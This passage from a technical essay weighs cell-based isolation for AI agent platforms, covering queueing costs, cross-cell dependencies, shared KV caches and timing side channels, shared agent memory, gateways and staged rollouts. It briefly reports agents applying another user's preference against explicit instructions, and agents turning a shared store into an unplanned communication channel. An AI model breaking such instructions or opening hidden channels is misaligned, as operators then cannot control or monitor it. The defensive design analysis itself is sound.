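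A standard formula gives the chance that a new task has to wait. It assumes that tasks arrive independently at random, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short tasks and a few long ones), that servers take tasks in order of arrival, and that no task is abandoned while waiting. The formula then gives a 24% chance of waiting in the pool of 110 servers and 17% in a cell of 14. With 13 servers per cell, the chance rises to 29%, so a cell needs at least 14 to keep waits as rare as in the pool. If tasks take a minute on average, the average delay is still longer in the cells, at 2.6 seconds compared with 1.4 in the pool, because a queue behind 14 servers moves more slowly.

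Agents don't fit these assumptions well. Their tasks may last seconds or hours, and one task can start several others. Such bursts increase the spare capacity a system needs, with or without cells. Pooling helps only when some tenants are quiet while others are busy. If they all start work at nine in the morning, the pool has no idle servers for them to share.

Pooling also explains why AWS describes shuffle sharding as usually free but cells as expensive. Under shuffle sharding, when one customer is quiet, others can use the same servers. A cell's idle servers can't serve customers in another cell, and even a small cell needs its own load balancer and database.

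An application can be divided into cells without adding servers, as in AWS's example with 30, but its customers may wait more. If the servers are 80% busy, dividing them into three cells of ten raises the chance of waiting from 17% to 41%, by the same formula. Each small cell has fewer idle servers, which fits AWS's suggestion that smaller cells are less likely to have idle resources, but the cells in the ten-cell example have 40 spare servers in total, compared with ten in the pool.

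A provider wastes much more capacity by reserving separate servers for AI models that few people use than it would by keeping ten busy cells separate. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets many models share a pool of graphics processors. Alibaba Cloud tested it for several months in its model marketplace and needed 213 processors instead of 1,192, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*.

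### When one task needs several cells

A cell protects a customer only if the customer's work stays inside it. Suppose an agent's task uses five services, and each service divides its data among the same ten cells by a different partition key. The memory store might use the record number and the payment service the invoice number. The five parts of the task then end up in unrelated cells. When one cell fails, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it held none of the five parts, so the failure disrupts 41% of tasks, although the cell holds only 10% of the data. With ten services it disrupts 65% of tasks, and with twenty 88%.

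Such tasks can even become less reliable than before the division. Suppose the undivided platform was down 0.1% of the time, and each cell is now down just as often. A task depends on 4.1 different cells on average, so it runs into an outage about 0.41% of the time, or about 36 hours a year instead of nine.

If a task uses five services, each placed at random in one of ten cells, all five will be in the same cell in only one task out of 10,000. The first service can be in any cell, but each of the other four has a one-in-ten chance of being in the same one. AWS warns that dependencies between cells "can quickly eliminate the benefits" of having them.

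The remedy is to group services by task. If all five services assign work to cells by customer number, everything a customer's task needs is in one cell, and a failed cell again disrupts 10% of tasks. Slack did something similar by letting services call only others in the same zone. The grouping has to be nearly complete. If four of the five services are in the customer's cell and the fifth is in a random one, one failed cell still disrupts 19% of tasks.

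Some services, such as a directory of all customers, exist only once. To group them into cells, the operator has to put a copy in every cell, and each copy needs its own spare capacity. Agents add a difficulty that Slack didn't have, because they choose their tools during a task. The operator can learn from logs which tools agents usually combine, but not which ones the next task will need. Other tasks involve two customers in different cells, such as a shop and a parcel carrier, and a question from one to the other has to cross a partition.

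### Repeating work that a shared cache would save

Separate caches stop one tenant from learning what another has asked a model, but the model then has to process the same text again for each tenant. If the agents of 100 tenants all start with the same 10,000-token manual, the model processes it once with a shared cache and 100 times with separate caches, for a total of a million tokens. This makes little difference to a busy tenant, whose first request fills the cache for the next thousand, but if a tenant's requests are so rare that the cache has always expired, the model has to process the whole manual every time.

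*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much isolation delays the first word of an answer. Separate caches increased the wait by 2.3 to 8.9% for a Llama 2 model (released in 2023) with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3 to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

SafeKV, a proposed system, separates only text that looks private and shares the rest, so its protection depends on recognising what is private. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) reports that this cut the extra waiting time from 50% to 12% on a model with 235 billion parameters. SafeKV's average success rate against attacks was above 94%, so some still got through.

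An operator can also let a group of tenants, such as the subsidiaries of one company, share a cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) notes that separate caches lose efficiency in proportion to how often the beginning of a request matches text from another tenant. Tenants whose requests have no text in common therefore lose almost nothing by using separate caches.

### What agents can't learn from one another

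Separate memories stop bad records from spreading, but each agent then has to make the same discoveries for itself. In a test in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their experience answered 62% of questions correctly after 50 questions each. An agent working alone needed 500 questions to do as well. The group also used 500 questions in total, so sharing saved time by dividing the work. All ten agents did the same kind of work, which makes shared experience more useful.

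In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models tasks on recorded web pages and counted how often an agent chose both the right element on the page and the right action. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the agent was right in 36.9% of steps without memory, 43.1% with its own user's memory and 47.2% when it could also use other users' experience. Across the four models, sharing added between 2.4 and 4.1 percentage points.

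The main test favoured sharing, because no user had any experience of the website on which the agent was tested. When the researchers redistributed the same experience so that users already knew more of the websites, the benefit disappeared:

| Tasks for which the user already had experience of the website | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points |
| 99% | −0.1 points |

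A tenant whose agents do the same work every day therefore loses little by keeping its memory separate. The loss is greatest for new tenants and rare tasks. *MemCo* (2026) similarly cautions that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment.

Hu and colleagues also show that an operator can share part of a memory and keep the rest private. Their system shares procedures, such as how to complete a form, but looks up preferences only in the user's own store. On tasks involving personal preferences, it did better on average than a version that also retrieved other users' preferences. In that version, agents sometimes applied another user's preference even though it was labeled with its owner and the instructions forbade using it.

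The quality of the shared experience matters too. Replacing people's correct demonstrations with agents' own attempts lowered the score by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 points without it. The comparison is uneven because only the shared memory contained experience of the websites being tested.

### Tasks that are impossible without a shared store

Agents can't complete some tasks without exchanging information. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store that the instructions described as a workspace, without telling them that other agents existed. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of a number and got 39, while another did the same with a different number and got 34. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, although neither had the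 other's number.

With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher programmed independently, they did so in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store, they never succeeded. The researchers designed the task to require a shared store, so an operator can't infer from this result how many real tasks depend on one.

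It does show that a store can become a communication channel without anyone planning it. Whether agents used it that way depended on one ordinary sentence telling them to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that sentence, the number of runs in which one agent read another's entry fell from 50 to one. An operator can't rely on such a store for cooperation, since a small change to the instructions may end it. The operator also can't assume that agents are isolated just because they have never used the store to communicate.

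### Running many copies

Every cell also needs updates, monitoring and repairs. In *Blast Radius Reduction for large-scale distributed systems*, Tang, an engineer at Huawei, asks how a team would manage a hundred clusters instead of one, and whether it can really split a 100-gigabyte cache into one-gigabyte pieces. Tang concludes that cells are "definitely NOT for small scale systems".

Automation handles most of the routine work, but rare problems become more frequent as the number of cells grows. Suppose an operator releases ten updates a day to every cell, and the check after each update raises a false alarm one time in 1,000. With one cell, engineers investigate a false alarm about every 100 days. With a hundred cells, they investigate about one a day. AWS adds that monitoring tools have to show each cell separately and trace which cell handled a request. Otherwise, a failure that affects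 1% of customers can go unnoticed in the average.

### Open networks, checked gateways and closed groups

Connecting agents takes much less work with common standards. MCP standardizes how agents connect to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardizes messages between agents from different developers. Without a standard, 20 agent platforms and 50 tools could need 1,000 adapters. With one, each platform and each tool needs a single adapter, or 70 in all.

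Ten cells can all use a common standard such as MCP without being connected or sharing servers or data. But incompatibility used to keep many systems apart by accident. Standards remove that barrier, so the operator has to decide which connections to allow.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider this choice on a larger scale. They imagine "sandbox economies", markets where AI agents trade services with one another, and ask how permeable their boundaries should be, meaning how far events inside can affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, without anyone designing it. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments.

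In an open network, any agent can contact any other. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict which connections will be useful. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of research agents that pay one another for access to data, instruments and simulators belonging to many organisations. A list of approved partners would exclude a small laboratory that has the right data if nobody on the project knew of it. An open network also has no central gateway whose failure would stop everyone, and warnings about a bad tool can spread as freely as the tool did.

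When agents work in closed groups, we can know the worst case in advance. If 100 agents can exchange messages only among themselves, a harmful message can reach at most 100 agents, even if every filter fails and nobody notices for a week. This matters most where agents act faster than people can intervene. Tomašev and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest that high-risk sectors may have to test agents in a sealed environment first, while low-risk sectors may not. But a completely sealed economy would be useless because its results could never reach anyone.

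A checked gateway suits tasks that need only a few kinds of exchange with the outside. The shop's returns agent needs a parcel's location, but it doesn't need an open-ended conversation with the carrier's agent to get it. The gateway can accept a parcel number, a status from a fixed list and a date, and reject everything else. This leaves no field for a hidden instruction, though a false status can still get through. The operator can also log every exchange, limit how many are allowed and close the gateway in an emergency.

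The gateway can itself fail or make mistakes. If it wrongly refuses 1% of messages and a task needs 20 messages, about 18% of tasks will have at least one refused. It also handles everyone's traffic, so an attacker who takes it over gains a great deal.

A gateway is the best starting point for most agent platforms because the operator can widen it as new needs appear. Closed groups are better for actions that nobody can undo, such as large payments. Open connections are reasonable where a mistake would do little harm, for example when an agent compares published prices and a person makes the purchase.

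An operator can't fully control this choice alone. If the shop accepts messages only from its carrier, but the carrier's agent talks to everyone, the shop is indirectly connected to everyone too. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem. A company that closes its boundary loses business immediately, while much of the benefit goes to others, who are less likely to suffer from a fault that started at that company. They propose common rules, such as registering agents, issuing verifiable credentials and monitoring. They also suggest a separate currency for agents, so that people supervising its exchange into ordinary money could slow a crisis before it spread.

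### The cost of waiting

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change, but it also delays useful changes. The delay matters most when the change fixes a security flaw. Cloudflare's outage on December 5, 2025, happened while its engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and the company wrote that it "needed to get ahead of the attackers" (Cloudflare).

Suppose an operator installs a security fix in ten cells, one per hour. The first cell gets it immediately and the last after nine hours, so the cells are unprotected for a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 cell-hours. Suppose also that the fix has a 1% chance of being faulty, in which case it stops every cell it reaches for an hour. Installing it everywhere at once would cause an average of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 cell-hours of outage. With the staged rollout, the operator notices the fault in the first cell and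 stops, so the average is 0.01. Staging therefore prevents an average of 0.09 cell-hours of outage but adds 45 cell-hours without the fix.

If a successful attack does as much harm as an hour's outage of one cell, releasing a fix in stages is worthwhile only if attackers succeed less than once in 500 unprotected cell-hours. If attackers steal data and do 100 times as much harm, the limit is once in 50,000 cell-hours. Ten-minute stages reduce the unprotected time to 7.5 cell-hours, which makes staging worthwhile at up to six times the attack rate, but they help only if a faulty fix fails within ten minutes.

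The operator can also start with the cells that attackers are most likely to target, or switch off the vulnerable feature in cells that are still waiting. Switching something off is also a change and can go wrong, as it did with Cloudflare's testing tool. Cloudflare wrote that it didn't need the tool at the time, so it didn't have to choose between safety and speed for that change. It later judged that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

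### Who goes first

Some group has to receive each change first. Cloudflare starts with its own employees, then moves to customers on the free plan. It also updates its least critical groups faster and more often than its most critical ones. It expects a bad change to its Workers service to affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it.

There are good reasons to release changes to free customers first. An outage of a personal website usually does less harm than an outage of a bank, and paying customers finance the service. Free customers also get security fixes sooner. But whether a customer pays is a poor measure of how much harm an outage would do. A small charity's helpline may use the free plan, and a large company may pay for a website that hardly anyone visits. Free customers also may not know that they test changes for everyone else.

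Free customers may also be poor testers. The fault in December affected only customers with a particular set of security rules. If mainly paying customers use a feature, a change to it can pass the free stage without anyone trying it. The first group should include some customers of every important kind, preferably volunteers who get something in return.

Rotating which customers receive changes first would spread the risk. Suppose an operator releases 50 changes a week, one change in 1,000 causes an outage, and the first group contains 1% of customers. Customers who always go first would have about 2.6 outages a year, whereas if 100 groups took turns, each would have one about every 38 years. But a hospital would then occasionally go first too, so the operator might exempt customers for whom any outage is dangerous. The other customers would then have to accept slightly more risk.

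The best agents for testing a change first are those whose mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, an agent that drafts replies for a person to approve can get a new model version before one that issues refunds.

### Choosing the size of a cell

An operator can compare different numbers of cells by adding up the yearly cost of outages, spare capacity, upkeep and work that crosses between cells for each number. The following example uses invented prices for the platform with a load of 100 servers.

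- Faults that a cell can contain, such as poison requests, would cost $2 million a year if each affected everyone.
- Each spare server costs $10,000 a year, and so does the upkeep of each cell.
- Work between cells, such as checking messages and waiting for answers, would cost $500,000 a year if every call left its cell.

The table compares tasks that stay in one cell with tasks whose five services are scattered at random. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

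| Cells | Spare servers and upkeep | Outages, tasks in one cell | Total, tasks in one cell | Outages, scattered tasks | Cross-cell work, scattered tasks | Total, scattered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 2,000 | 2,110 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,110 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,345 | 400 | 2,045 |
| 10 | 500 | 200 | 700 | 819 | 450 | 1,769 |
| 20 | 800 | 100 | 900 | 452 | 475 | 1,727 |

Five or ten cells cut the total cost by two-thirds if each task stays in one cell, but even 20 cells save less than a fifth if tasks are scattered. With ten cells, grouping the services would save over $1 million a year, so the operator should do that before adding more cells. Faults that strike all cells together add the same amount to every row, so they don't affect the choice.

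A smaller platform may do better with fewer cells. If outages cost a tenth as much, an undivided platform would cost $310,000 a year, while five cells would cost $340,000 even with perfect grouping. The table also leaves out slower security fixes and lost learning, which are both disadvantages of having many cells.

Operators know what their servers cost, but nobody has yet measured several of the other inputs for agents:

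- **How often containable faults occur.** Wu's study of a single system, for example, can't show this.
- **How many cells a typical task needs.** This depends on the tools that agents choose while they work.
- **What a blocked exchange costs.** Hu and colleagues measured the benefit of shared experience in test scores, which don't translate directly into money or failed tasks.
- **How often a fault passes from one cell to another.** The outage column assumes that it never does.

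An operator can estimate the share of tasks that one cell's failure would stop by running a drill: switching off one of ten equal cells at a quiet time and counting the tasks that fail. If about 10% fail, the services are well grouped. If closer to 40% fail, most tasks depend on several cells.
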